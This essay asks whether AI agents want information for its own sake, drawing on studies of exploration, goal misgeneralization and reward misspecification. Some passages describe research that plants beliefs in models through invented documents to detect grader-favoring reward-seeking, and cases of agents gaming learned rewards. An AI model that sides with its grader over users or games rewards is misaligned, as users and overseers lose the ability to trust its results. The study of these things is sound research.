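Raising the price of information shows how much an agent wants it, but an agent with either motive will buy less as the price rises. To tell the motives apart, the observer has to know the price at which an agent that wants information only for the task would stop buying, which depends on what the agent believes. If it thinks the 80 percent sensor is right 90 percent of the time, it should be willing to pay up to 0.3. Even a free signal may take effort to absorb. Economists often model this effort as proportional to the signal's information gain, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* explains, so an agent that studies a free but useless signal may still be giving something up.

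An experimenter can also let the agent finish its task and see whether it keeps looking. If a cleaning robot has cleaned every floor and still goes around opening doors, it might want to know what is behind them, or it might doubt that it has finished or expect another errand. Suppose it takes one second to look into a room, and the robot sees a 1 percent chance of a later errand on which having looked would save two minutes. Looking saves 1.2 seconds on average, which is more than the one second it takes, so the possible errand is reason enough to look. The experimenter can rule out such remote uses only by convincing the robot that there will be no more errands, for example because someone is about to wipe its memory.

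Checking whether the robot stops looking when its task ends works as a test only if there is still something to find out. The KL agent in Aslanides's maze, which wanted knowledge as an end, also stopped seeking information once it had nothing left to learn, so stopping alone doesn't show that the robot wanted knowledge only as a means.

A robot may also keep opening doors out of habit. An experimenter could check for this by covering the door labels and putting a floor plan on the wall. If the robot wants to know what the rooms are for, it should go to the floor plan. If it still stops in front of each covered label, it is probably repeating a routine that used to work.

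Changing the task can give sharper evidence, because information gain doesn't depend on payoffs. Suppose the two-door agent can choose between the 80 percent sensor and the detector that lights up the correct door half the time and otherwise stays dark. At first the prize is worth 1 behind either door. The experimenter then raises its value to 1.5 behind the right-hand door.

| Signal | Information gain (bits) | Expected payoff, equal prizes | Expected payoff, larger prize on the right |
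|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent sensor | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Detector | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

An agent that cares only about the prize has no reason to prefer either signal at first, and should choose the sensor after the change. An agent that wants only bits should choose the detector both times. If an agent wants both, its second choice puts a limit on how much it values a bit. If it chooses the detector, it gives up 0.06 in expected payoff for an extra 0.22 bits, so it must value a bit at about 0.28 or more.

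An agent that sticks with the detector may also not have noticed the new prize, or it may need to make a forecast later. The observer learns very little from the test when the information is broadly useful, such as the layout of a building, because a robot that wants the layout only as a means will keep asking about it across tasks.

### Changing what the agent believes about the use

An agent acts on what it thinks the information is good for, so an experimenter could change that belief and leave everything else the same. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports a related test of whether language models value some situations because of what they lead to. The test used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states, two final states, and the probabilities of each starting state leading to each final state. In larger models, the value a model gave to a starting state more closely matched the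 values of the final states it was likely to lead to. The match disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. None of the scenarios tested whether models value information, but a researcher could use the same method to test whether a model values a piece of information because of what it leads to.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a more controlled way to change a belief. They take two copies of a language model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. The documents for one copy imply that the grader that scores the model's answers prefers one way of writing code and that users prefer another. The documents for the other copy imply the reverse. Then both copies write code. If f is one of the two coding styles, the measure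 is

(share of answers in style f when the grader prefers f) − (share in style f when users prefer f).

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers don't state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might not believe the statement or might recognize that it is being tested.

Højmark and colleagues describe the preferences of two parties because describing only one misled them in early experiments. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a coding style that European law supposedly required. The model concluded that the leadership must approve of the law, so it adopted the style. When two parties want opposite things, the model has to choose between them. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. They report that it identified the right party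 every time on short programming tasks, but that on three other evaluations a model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader.

This study did not test for information seeking, but its design could be adapted to do so. Suppose there are two archives and the model has time to read only one. The documents for one copy say that the model's later tasks will draw on the north archive and that it will never need the south archive. The other copy's documents say the reverse. A model that wants information only as a means should read whichever archive it expects to need, so the two copies' choices should differ greatly. A model that wants knowledge for its own sake has no reason to prefer the archive it will need, as long as both offer the same amount to learn. The documents would have to say that they do, because the model might otherwise assume that the archive it will need also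 offers more to learn.

A gap near zero would be hard to interpret, because the model might want knowledge as an end, open the same archive out of habit, or have failed to remember what the documents said. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often recite an implanted fact when asked but did not reliably use it in complex tasks, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only reflect a poor setup. Training on the documents may also change the model in other ways. Researchers would therefore have to try the archive test first on models they had trained to have one motive or the other. Højmark and colleagues expect their technique to work for other dispositions, such as sycophancy, but have explored this very little.

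### Curiosity as a kind of computation

If behavior is ambiguous, one option is to define curiosity by what happens inside the agent. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, do this for agents built on language models, and write that "The category is computational, not behavioral". They require a curious agent to do four things:

- predict how its environment will respond to its actions,
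- improve those predictions during a task because of what it observes,
- choose actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions, and
- keep the improvement after the original observations have left its context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take into account.

An agent whose curiosity is open-ended must also decide for itself what to investigate.

Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of an agent studying a new material. It could generate many varied hypotheses, test them in any order and add the failures to its notes, which they call stochastic exploration. A curious agent would instead predict the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, run the most informative experiment, update the hypotheses and use the result to choose the next experiment. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language model agents mostly explore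 stochastically. They cite as an exception WorldLLM, a system that keeps a list of hypotheses in plain language and favors actions whose results those hypotheses predict badly.

Amayuelas and colleagues discuss three objections. The first is that a language model already learns within a task, because its predictions improve as its context fills with observations. They grant that this may satisfy the first two requirements, but reply that the model doesn't choose its actions to improve its predictions, and that it loses the improvement when the observations leave the context. The second is that agents with tools already interact with their environment. They answer that interaction is necessary but not sufficient, and cite a study in which agents came across useful information and failed to act on it. The third is that reinforcement learning updates the model's weights. They reply that it usually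 does so between tasks, which is too late to affect what the agent investigates during a task.

Part of their case rests on the fact that a language model in use is a fixed function from context to output. That alone can't rule out curiosity, because the KL agent is also a fixed function, from everything it has observed so far to its next action. The KL agent differs from an agent that samples at random in how it chooses its actions, so whether an agent counts as curious depends mostly on the third requirement.

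Amayuelas and colleagues propose a behavioral test for that requirement. When several actions are about equally good for the task, a curious agent should prefer the most informative one, and the preference should disappear when researchers remove the internal signal that rewards learning. The first half of this test is weaker than requiring the agent to give something up for useless information. The agent gives up almost nothing by choosing the informative action, and it might choose that action because the information has some remote use.

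The second half can distinguish the two agents, which behavior alone could not. If researchers remove the reward for learning from an agent that values information for its own sake, it stops seeking information. An agent preparing a forecast has no such reward to remove, so it keeps seeking information as long as it expects to have to make the forecast.

Researchers can do this only if they can find the signal. They can check the design of a system with separate, readable parts, but in a trained network the relevant computation may be spread through the weights. Amayuelas and colleagues say researchers should then conclude that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, which leaves open whether the system is curious.

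*What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) uses "model curiosity" only for observable behavior, without attributing any inner state to the model. It studies the questions that language models ask people, and found that people engaged more fully after curiosity-oriented ones. A behavioral definition suits a study of conversations, but it would count the agent that wants bits for their own sake and the agent preparing a forecast as equally curious.

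Even the computational definition doesn't fully separate ends from means. An agent could have an internal reward for learning and a controller that turns the reward down whenever learning stops helping with the task. The agent would meet all four requirements while it was learning, but lose interest once the knowledge had no further use. To detect such a controller, researchers would have to examine what controls the reward, or tell the agent that the task is over and see whether it keeps trying to learn.

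## How training produces information seeking, and when it could become an end

An agent can learn to explore without being rewarded for gaining information. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a language model only on the reward for its task, and it learned to try out its options before settling on one. Such exploration starts as a means, and training might turn it into an end, but most of the evidence on that comes from agents that kept pursuing other means, such as keys, after those means had stopped being useful.

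### Exploring because it pays

The simplest task in the study is a three-armed bandit, a row of three levers that each have their own chance of paying out. The agent pulls one lever per episode. After each episode, the levers have a 1/n chance of getting new payout rates, so each set of rates lasts n episodes on average.

A case with two levers shows why n matters. Lever A always pays 0.6. Lever B pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. B pays 0.5 on average, so trying it once lowers the agent's expected reward in that episode by 0.1. If B pays 1, the agent can keep choosing it and gain 0.4 in every later episode, so the trial is worth 0.2 per later episode on average. The agent can expect n − 1 later episodes, so trying B first changes its expected total by 0.2(n − 1) − 0.1, which is a gain of 5.7 when n is 30 and a loss of 0.1 when n is 1. An agent that forgets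 the result loses 0.1 on average by trying B, whatever n is, and an agent that considers only the current episode never tries B.

Rentschler and Roberts therefore expected an agent to explore only if its tasks recur, it has a memory, and its training gives early actions credit for later reward. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, on records of random play to estimate how much reward each action would bring, given the recent actions, observations and rewards. The model got no bonus for trying anything new. On their scale, random play scores 0 and an agent with perfect knowledge of the levers scores 1.

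| Average episodes with the same levers | Trained model | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 |

Thompson sampling is a standard method of exploring. It draws a random guess about each lever's reward from its current beliefs, pulls the lever with the highest guess, and updates its beliefs. The trained model did better than Thompson sampling at every level of recurrence, although its score of 0.043 is too close to zero to distinguish from random play.

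The scores also depended on the model's memory. Those in the table come from a model that could take in its last 1,024 tokens, the small units of text that language models process. With 64 tokens the model still scored 0.547, but with 32 it scored −0.052, no better than chance.

When Rentschler and Roberts tested the third condition by changing the training to count only the current episode's reward, the model surprisingly did about as well on the levers as before. It varied its choices at first and became more consistent as it gathered evidence. The researchers suggest, but have not proved, that the model's estimates shift with incidental details of its recent history. Those shifts would act like the random guesses in Thompson sampling, so the researchers call the effect pseudo-Thompson sampling.

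If that is right, the model pulled an unfamiliar lever because that lever happened to look best at that moment, and what it learned was a side effect. It was therefore not seeking information in the sense used here, though an observer who saw only the pulls could not tell them apart from a deliberate experiment.

Long-term credit did help on a harder task, in which the agent had to cross a grid with holes in it and earned more for reaching the goal sooner. The score rose from 0.408 to 0.670 when training also counted reward from later episodes.

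Rentschler and Roberts measure exploration mainly by reward, so a score of zero does not show that the model stopped exploring. If the levers change after every episode, nothing the agent learns about them is useful, and every strategy scores about zero however much it explores. Similarly, a model with a 32-token memory might try every lever and forget the results. In both cases, the scores show only that exploring no longer increased reward. The records of which grid squares the agent visited are more direct evidence. The agent spread out from the start and later concentrated on routes to the goal, although in some runs it wasted time walking into walls or never found the goal.

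Training on task reward can also produce too little exploration. In *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) observed that agents in a grid game found one goal square and then stopped looking for others. The researchers set aside some episodes for exploring and ignored the reward from those episodes when they updated the agent, so training reinforced exploration only when it led to reward later. This change gave the best final score in the game, but exploration was still only a means to reward.

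### Keys that open nothing

Training corrects a useless habit only if the habit lowers reward during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested this in 2021 with a maze of keys and chests, much like the earlier example of keys and boxes. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

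The agent routinely collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detours delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had. The researchers suggest that it learned to gather keys partly because keys offer more frequent feedback than chests, and because more keys generally meant more reward in training.

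Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured what share of the training levels had to be different to correct this. Their usual levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and they mixed in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. Standard training kept producing agents that collected too many keys until the levels with more keys than chests made up about 10 percent of the total. In a simpler maze, where the agent could confuse a piece of cheese with the dish it usually lay on, it was enough for about 1 percent of levels to separate the two.

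They also proved that training may not correct a wrong goal if the levels that distinguish it from the right one are rare. Suppose an agent can score between 0 and 1 on each level, and only 1 percent of levels distinguish the two goals. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent's average score is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may leave the wrong goal in place.

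One remedy is to train the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. On levels with keys and chests, the most flexible version of this method worked well when the researchers calculated the best score exactly. It did worse than ordinary training when they estimated that score from the agent's own play, because agents seldom did well on levels with few chests.

A language model can pursue a useless key even without training on the maze. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. Of its few unnecessary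 moves, 75 percent were toward the key. In a different maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Their prompt also explained what keys and doors do, which may have drawn its attention to the key. The model could see the whole maze, so it had no reason to expect a hidden door, and picking up the key gave it no new information. The result is therefore evidence that models can pursue a useless means, but not evidence about information seeking in particular. Neither this experiment nor the one with chests shows whether the agent wanted keys or was following a habit.

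### A small reward for a means

In the keys-and-chests experiment, the agent learned the wrong thing from a correct reward. The reward itself can also be wrong, by treating a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that assumes she enjoys them will serve them more often, even though she might have preferred a healthier ice cream.

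Designers often teach a system what to reward by asking people to compare short stretches of behavior. People tend to prefer a stretch that leaves the agent well placed for later, but the usual methods treat that preference as evidence that the stretch is good in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way and compare single steps, with enough data the learned reward for each state matches its long-run value, which includes the reward likely to follow.

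The main example, which has three states, shows how much harm a small mistake of this kind can do. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to a middle state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to a final state, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state, one in the middle state and one in the final state. It earns 99 in 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average.

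Now suppose the learned reward gives the middle state M/20, which is 5, instead of −1. Under this reward, an agent that always moves on earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. An agent that stays in the middle state earns 5 per step, so it does better to stay forever. Under the correct reward, it loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result. With these numbers, any learned reward above about 0.99 for the middle state keeps the agent there, although the final state gives 100.

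Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens when the learned reward mixes in any fixed share of long-run value, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof covers only this example, but they expect the problem wherever the agent can return often to states that are valuable only for what they lead to, but can't return often to states with high reward.

A real case comes from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent had to get past a ladder to obtain a key and finish the level. Finishing ended the game, and the agent's learned reward also favored the top of the ladder, so it stayed there indefinitely.

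### Why information is a candidate

Nobody has shown that a trained agent came to want information as an end in this way. The possibility is an inference from these cases, though information resembles the keys and the ladder in several respects.

Information is useful in almost every task, so training may contain few situations in which looking is pointless. If 1 percent of episodes offer a useless look, and taking it reduces that episode's reward by 1 percent, an agent that always looks loses only 0.01 percent of its reward overall. Training may never correct so small a loss. Information also tends to come earlier and more often than the final reward, as the keys did.

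Gathering information is also easy to repeat. Suppose a cleaning robot takes an hour to clean a building and gets a reward of 60 for it, or 1 per minute. If its designers also give it 0.5 each time it reads a door label, and it can read six labels a minute, it gets 3 per minute from reading labels, so it gets the most reward by doing only that and never cleaning.

That trap depends on what the designers reward. If they reward only new information, the robot has nothing more to gain from the 40 labels once it has read them all, which it can do in about seven minutes. Information differs from the ladder here because an agent can learn a fact only once, unless it forgets. A language model that can search the web would take far longer to run out of new facts.

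It may also be harder for training to attach value to information than to keys. All the keys in a maze look alike, but a door label and a search result have little in common except that they reduce uncertainty. An agent might more easily come to value opening doors or running searches, and keep doing so when there was nothing left to find. This would be a habit left over from information seeking rather than a desire for knowledge as an end.

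A reward learned through training can also capture when information is worth having. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained an agent to maximize an intrinsic reward, while a second process adjusted that reward so that agents trained on it would earn as much task reward as possible over a lifetime of many episodes.

In one test, an invisible goal stayed in the same place throughout each agent's lifetime. The intrinsic reward came to favor visiting new places before the agent found the goal and returning to the goal afterward. Two standard exploration rewards, one based on visit counts and one on prediction errors, kept drawing the agent away from the goal after it had been found.

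The agent was rewarded for exploring, but the process that shaped its reward favored exploration as a means to an end. If the task changed, the reward might no longer encourage the exploration that serves that end. Every lifetime in training had just one goal, so in a building with two goals the same reward would presumably stop the agent from looking for the second.

### When a bonus for information pays

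Training is more likely to preserve a general liking for information if that liking improves performance. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) works out when a bonus for information improves performance. It studies active inference, an approach from neuroscience in which an agent values each action for both the reward and the information the agent expects from it. The paper measures performance by regret, which is how much less total reward an agent gets than one that knows the environment and acts optimally.

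For a fixed reward, the plain information bonus shrinks too fast. After an agent has tried an action N times, the likely error in its estimate of the action's value is proportional to 1/√N, but the information from one more try is proportional to 1/N. After 10,000 tries, these factors are 0.01 and 0.0001. The bonus soon becomes too small to make up for an unlucky early estimate. An agent that always takes the action with the highest sum of estimated value and bonus therefore has a real chance of abandoning the best action for good, and its regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of episodes.

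Taking the square root of the information gain, suitably scaled, solves this problem. But the guarantee is no better than that of Bayes-UCBVI, whose bonus depends only on uncertainty about the value of each action. So when the reward is fixed, a bonus for information brings no advantage in these guarantees.

The result changes if someone chooses the agent's goals after seeing its data. Suppose a robot has estimated how long hundreds of routes through a building take. For an errand fixed in advance, its estimate is probably close. But someone who has seen its records and knows the building can pick the errand that depends on its worst estimates. Bayes-UCBVI can fail badly in this case, and its regret can grow at least in proportion to K/ln K over K episodes. The corrected information bonus covers every possible goal at once and keeps the growth to about √K. Over a million episodes, ignoring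 constants, that is a regret of about 1,000 instead of 72,000.

Kandemir and Çelikok note that another established method, which keeps a margin of error around all of an action's possible results, gives similar protection. So the advantage comes from preparing for every goal, which an agent can do without an information bonus. There is no such advantage when the goals vary but are fixed in advance.

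These theorems compare rules for exploring and don't predict what training will produce, but they suggest that an agent trained for one unchanging task has little to gain from a general liking for information. An agent that sets its own goals based on what it finds has more to gain, and Kandemir and Çelikok mention this case. A language model may be in a similar position if its users choose their next request after reading its last answer.

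### Rewarding information directly

Designers of language models already reward information directly. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) trains a model that looks things up before it answers, and bases the reward on how much information each search yields about the answer.

Other rewards with the same purpose measure different things. In *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the "information gain reward" depends on how much of the correct answer appears in the text the model retrieves. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) rewards a model for each question that draws any missing information out of a user. It does this because long final answers are hard to score and useful questions are rare early in training.

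All these rewards are for information that bears on a task, so they don't reward knowledge in general. But a model can earn the reward for a good question or a good search and still do the task badly.

*InfoAgent* (2025) reports a case of this in which a search agent received a bonus for how much relevant information it found, on top of the reward for a correct answer. At a high setting, the bonus raised the agent's total reward by about 0.2 during training, partly because many failed attempts still earned it, but the agent's final performance did not improve. One suggested reason is that the questions were fairly easy, so the reward for correct answers was enough to teach most of the necessary skills.

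Here the designers rewarded a means without getting more of the end it was meant to serve. Marklund and colleagues warn about this kind of reward, but this result doesn't show that the model came to want information for its own sake.

### Curiosity or calculation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that capable agents will end up curious. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, they agree that any such agent has to investigate what it doesn't understand. But they argue that it doesn't need to enjoy discovery, because it can estimate what a piece of information is worth and act on the estimate. They expect different agents to make this calculation without sharing humans' curiosity.

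Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent could investigate things for no immediate reason and still seek information only as a means. They are answering the objection that nobody can foresee the value of some information. For example, someone who digs up an odd patch of soil out of curiosity may find buried treasure. They reply that an agent could notice that such discoveries are sometimes useful, set aside some effort for investigating oddities, and adjust the amount as it sees what works.

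They add that a calculating agent would have no reason to give itself a curiosity drive. They compare doing so to taking a pill that makes a person love opening car doors. Opening car doors is useful, but someone who loved it might keep opening and closing one and never get to the shops.

This argument is convincing for an agent that lacks curiosity and is deciding whether to add it, because by its current goals the agent gains nothing from wanting information more than it is worth. But the argument doesn't settle which goals training will leave in an agent before it can make such decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this, writing that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, as humans did. One of the AIs they imagine likes memory-efficient code because training built in an instinct that once served another goal.

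They also suggest that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. That depends on whether the AI values knowledge as an end. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants only titanium cubes and refuses to start pursuing happiness instead, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an agent that wants knowledge for its own sake should refuse to stop wanting it, because it would then learn less. An agent would willingly give up its curiosity drive only if the drive were an impulse that its goals didn't endorse.

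An agent that can't easily work out what information is worth may do better with a simple liking for new things, as Bennett and colleagues suggested about people. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when trained on a substitute reward. Training might therefore favor curiosity in weaker agents even if stronger ones could do without it.

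### The missing experiment

Bennett and colleagues gave people the chance to pay for information they couldn't use. No one appears to have published a similar test of a trained artificial agent.

The closest result is in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), which gave language model agents a search tool that kept returning useless results. The agents called the results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time but rarely stopped searching. After five useless results in a row, the small model Qwen3-8B gave an answer on only 1 of 292 questions, and the other models did so on at most 7 percent of questions.

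These agents kept asking for information they had judged useless, but they probably didn't want it as an end. An agent that valued knowledge for its own sake would have reason to leave a source that taught it nothing and try another. A simpler explanation, which the study favors, is that the agents failed to turn their judgment into a decision to stop.

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) found a different problem, in which agents regularly discovered unexpected and highly relevant information but ignored it. Solutions were placed where the agents would come across them while working. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks made the agents even less likely to respond to what they found.

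This is evidence that current agents are poor at using information as a means, at least information they weren't looking for. It is weaker evidence about whether they want information as an end, because an agent that wanted only to know things would have no reason to act on what it found.

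## Why the fact that an agent explores says little about its goal

An observer who sees an agent explore can use Bayes' rule to work out how much this reveals about its goal. Suppose the observer considers ten possible goals for a robot in an office building, all equally likely. Nine are errands, such as cleaning the floors or finding a particular person, and the tenth is to stay on its charger. Exploring an unfamiliar building helps with most goals, so the observer expects a robot with any of the nine errands to explore with probability 0.95. A robot that wants to stay on its charger might still look around for a spare outlet, so the observer expects it to explore with probability 0.2.

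If the robot explores, each errand gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 and the charger gets 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Dividing each weight by the total, 0.875, gives the new probabilities.

| | Before | If the robot explores | If it doesn't explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine errands | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.040 |
| Staying on the charger | 0.100 | 0.023 | 0.640 |
| Uncertainty about the goal (bits) | 3.32 | 3.25 | 2.08 |

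Seeing the robot explore removes only about 0.07 bits of uncertainty about its goal. It makes the charger a less likely goal, because a robot heading there has little need for knowledge. It doesn't help identify which errand the robot is on, since the robot is equally likely to explore whichever errand it has.

Watching for longer hardly helps. Even if the robot explores so many buildings that the observer can rule out the charger, nine equally likely errands remain, which leaves 3.17 bits of uncertainty. In this example, knowing only that the robot explores can therefore reduce the observer's uncertainty by at most about 0.15 bits.

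The result depends on how many goals need knowledge. If five of the ten were like staying on the charger, seeing the robot explore would remove about 0.33 bits of uncertainty about its goal. So someone who doubts that information seeking is convergent, perhaps because of Gallow's arguments, should learn more from seeing an agent explore than someone who thinks nearly every agent explores.

### When knowledge might be the goal

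The observer's list leaves out the possibility that the robot wants to know the building for its own sake. Such a robot is almost certain to explore, and a robot with an errand explores with probability 0.95, so the likelihood ratio between the two goals is about 1/0.95, or 1.05.

Suppose the observer gives the knowledge goal a prior probability of 1 percent and splits the rest equally among the other ten goals. Seeing the robot explore raises the probability of the knowledge goal to 1.14 percent, and most of that rise comes from the charger becoming less likely. Now suppose another observer starts out thinking the robot is equally likely to want knowledge or to be on an errand. Seeing the robot explore raises that observer's probability for knowledge to 51.3 percent. The two observers still disagree almost as much as before, because their conclusions depend mostly on their prior beliefs.

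Those beliefs have to come from evidence other than the exploring, such as how the designers built or trained the robot. A high prior that the robot wants knowledge as an end is justified if it runs the KL agent's code. Such a prior is much less justified for an agent trained on ordinary tasks, since nobody has shown that this training produces a desire for knowledge as an end.

Each new building is probably not an independent test, so the observer can't simply multiply by the ratio of 1.05 each time the robot explores another one. If the tests were independent, the odds in favor of the knowledge goal would grow tenfold after about 45 buildings. But perhaps the 5 percent of errand robots that don't explore are those that carry a floor plan. In that case, an errand robot that explores the first building has no floor plan and will explore the next building too, so seeing the robot explore again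 tells the observer nothing more about whether it wants knowledge. To get a larger ratio, the observer would have to see the robot seek information that an errand gives it little reason to want.

People who watch a machine learn sometimes say its goal is to gain knowledge. In the second experiment of *Can you see how I learn?*, 34 people watched videos of one simulated robot learning to clean a room and another learning to push medicine across a table. The researchers told them each robot's task and what earned it reward. Neither robot was rewarded for learning about its surroundings. Yet when asked about the robots' goals, some observers wrote things like "Map the area out in more detail", or suggested that a robot was testing how far its arm could reach.

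Some of these observers may have meant that the robot was learning about the room in order to clean it, but even that may have been wrong. Each video showed a robot acting on what it had learned by a given stage of training, and a robot at an early stage probably wanders because it hasn't yet learned where to go. Such answers almost disappeared by the final videos, when the robots had mastered their tasks. The observers seem to have mistaken a lack of skill for curiosity, which is easy to do because both lead a robot to places unrelated to its task.

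### When an agent doesn't explore

In the table, the observer learns much more about a robot's goal when the robot doesn't explore than when it does. If it doesn't explore, the probability that its goal is the charger rises to 64 percent, and the observer's uncertainty falls by 1.24 bits. But this assumes that a robot with an errand knows how to explore and sees that it should.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the robot is a poor explorer, which has a 20 percent chance of exploring regardless of its goal. If the robot doesn't explore, the probability that its goal is the charger rises only to 24 percent, while the probability that it is a poor explorer rises from 30 to 73 percent. So the observer learns more about the robot's ability than about its goal.

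This possibility is realistic, because language models differ greatly in how well they explore. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three simulated environments, with the same instruction to gather as much useful information as they could. The researchers had listed the places, objects and other facts that a good explorer should discover, and counted the share that each model found within 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5 percent and GPT-4.1 found 49.3 percent, while three small open models found between 22 and 31 percent. Some of the small models got stuck in loops or stopped early. Since all the models had the same instruction, an observer who attributed the gap to different assigned goals would be wrong.

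Training can also teach an agent not to explore. When Ye and colleagues trained one of the small models, Qwen3-4B, only to complete tasks, its coverage fell from 28.5 to 18.8 percent. Rentschler and Roberts found that task reward alone could teach a model to explore, but their model had to keep finding out which choices were rewarded. Ye and colleagues argue that the usual training tasks come from settings that stay the same, so an agent can succeed with familiar routines. In failed runs, agents trained only on tasks sought information in 1.0 percent of their actions, compared with 7.5 percent for agents that had also practiced exploring.

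An agent that explores badly enough can do better without exploring, even when its goal depends on knowing its surroundings. Ye and colleagues gave each model's notes to a separate agent that then attempted a task in the same environment. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised that agent's success rate by 8.6 percentage points on average, while notes from the small models lowered it by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

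More recent models still often fail to find out what they need to know. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), which tests whether agents can act in order to learn, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 41.4 percent of 35 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 35.7 percent, while the DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and GLM agents succeeded on at most 8.6 percent. On the tasks that left the agent to decide what to try, how often and when to stop, Opus 5.5 succeeded 30 percent of the time and four of the seven agents never succeeded. In *RoboQuest* (2026), a robot has to gather evidence by handling objects and decide when it knows enough, and the best agent succeeded in 23 percent of episodes. Some of these failures may be due to clumsy movement or poor use of the evidence, but all the agents had goals that required them to find something out.

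An agent that is falsely confident may not look for information, just like an agent that doesn't need it. Suppose a cleaning robot is 99 percent sure that the supply closet is in the east wing, when the evidence justifies only 50 percent. Going to the wrong wing would waste six minutes, so the robot estimates that checking would save it an average of 3.6 seconds (1 percent of six minutes). It therefore won't make a ten-second detour to check, and an onlooker can't tell from this whether it needs to find the closet.

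Language model agents often seem to decide too early in this way. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two peers, one of which was better. A standard exploration method tried both and then mostly chose the better one. The language model agents usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. An onlooker might think that they liked the worse peer or didn't care about the quality of the work.

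*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that were supposed to answer research questions. In pilot runs, they often explored too little and committed to an approach too quickly. The researchers then made the agents wait 48 hours before starting to write a paper, unless another agent judged that they had explored enough, but the agents still committed to unpromising approaches too soon.

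### Agents that ignored the answer

The clearest examples of agents neglecting information that would have served their goal are those that ignored planted solutions in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. Each solution was either a file in the agent's working folder or a command listed in a help page. The researchers counted how often the agent saw the solution and how often it did anything with it, such as opening the file.

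| Benchmark | Tasks | Saw the solution (% of runs) | Used it (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 79–81 | 37–50 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 53–98 | 6–17 |
| AppWorld | Everyday tasks in simulated apps | over 90 | under 7 |

The ranges cover three models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the most extreme result, on AppWorld. It saw a description of a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.5 percent of runs but called the command in only 0.5 percent.

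Changing the agent's tools changed how often it explored, even though its task stayed the same. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened the solution in 17.4 percent of runs when it had only a command line, and in 11.3 percent when it also had a file-editing tool. In a different agent program, adding the editing tool lowered the rate from 16.0 to 8.4 percent. Agents with the tool solved more tasks, so a general drop in performance doesn't explain the lower rate. The researchers suspect that an agent with an editing tool starts editing immediately, out of habit, instead of examining its surroundings.

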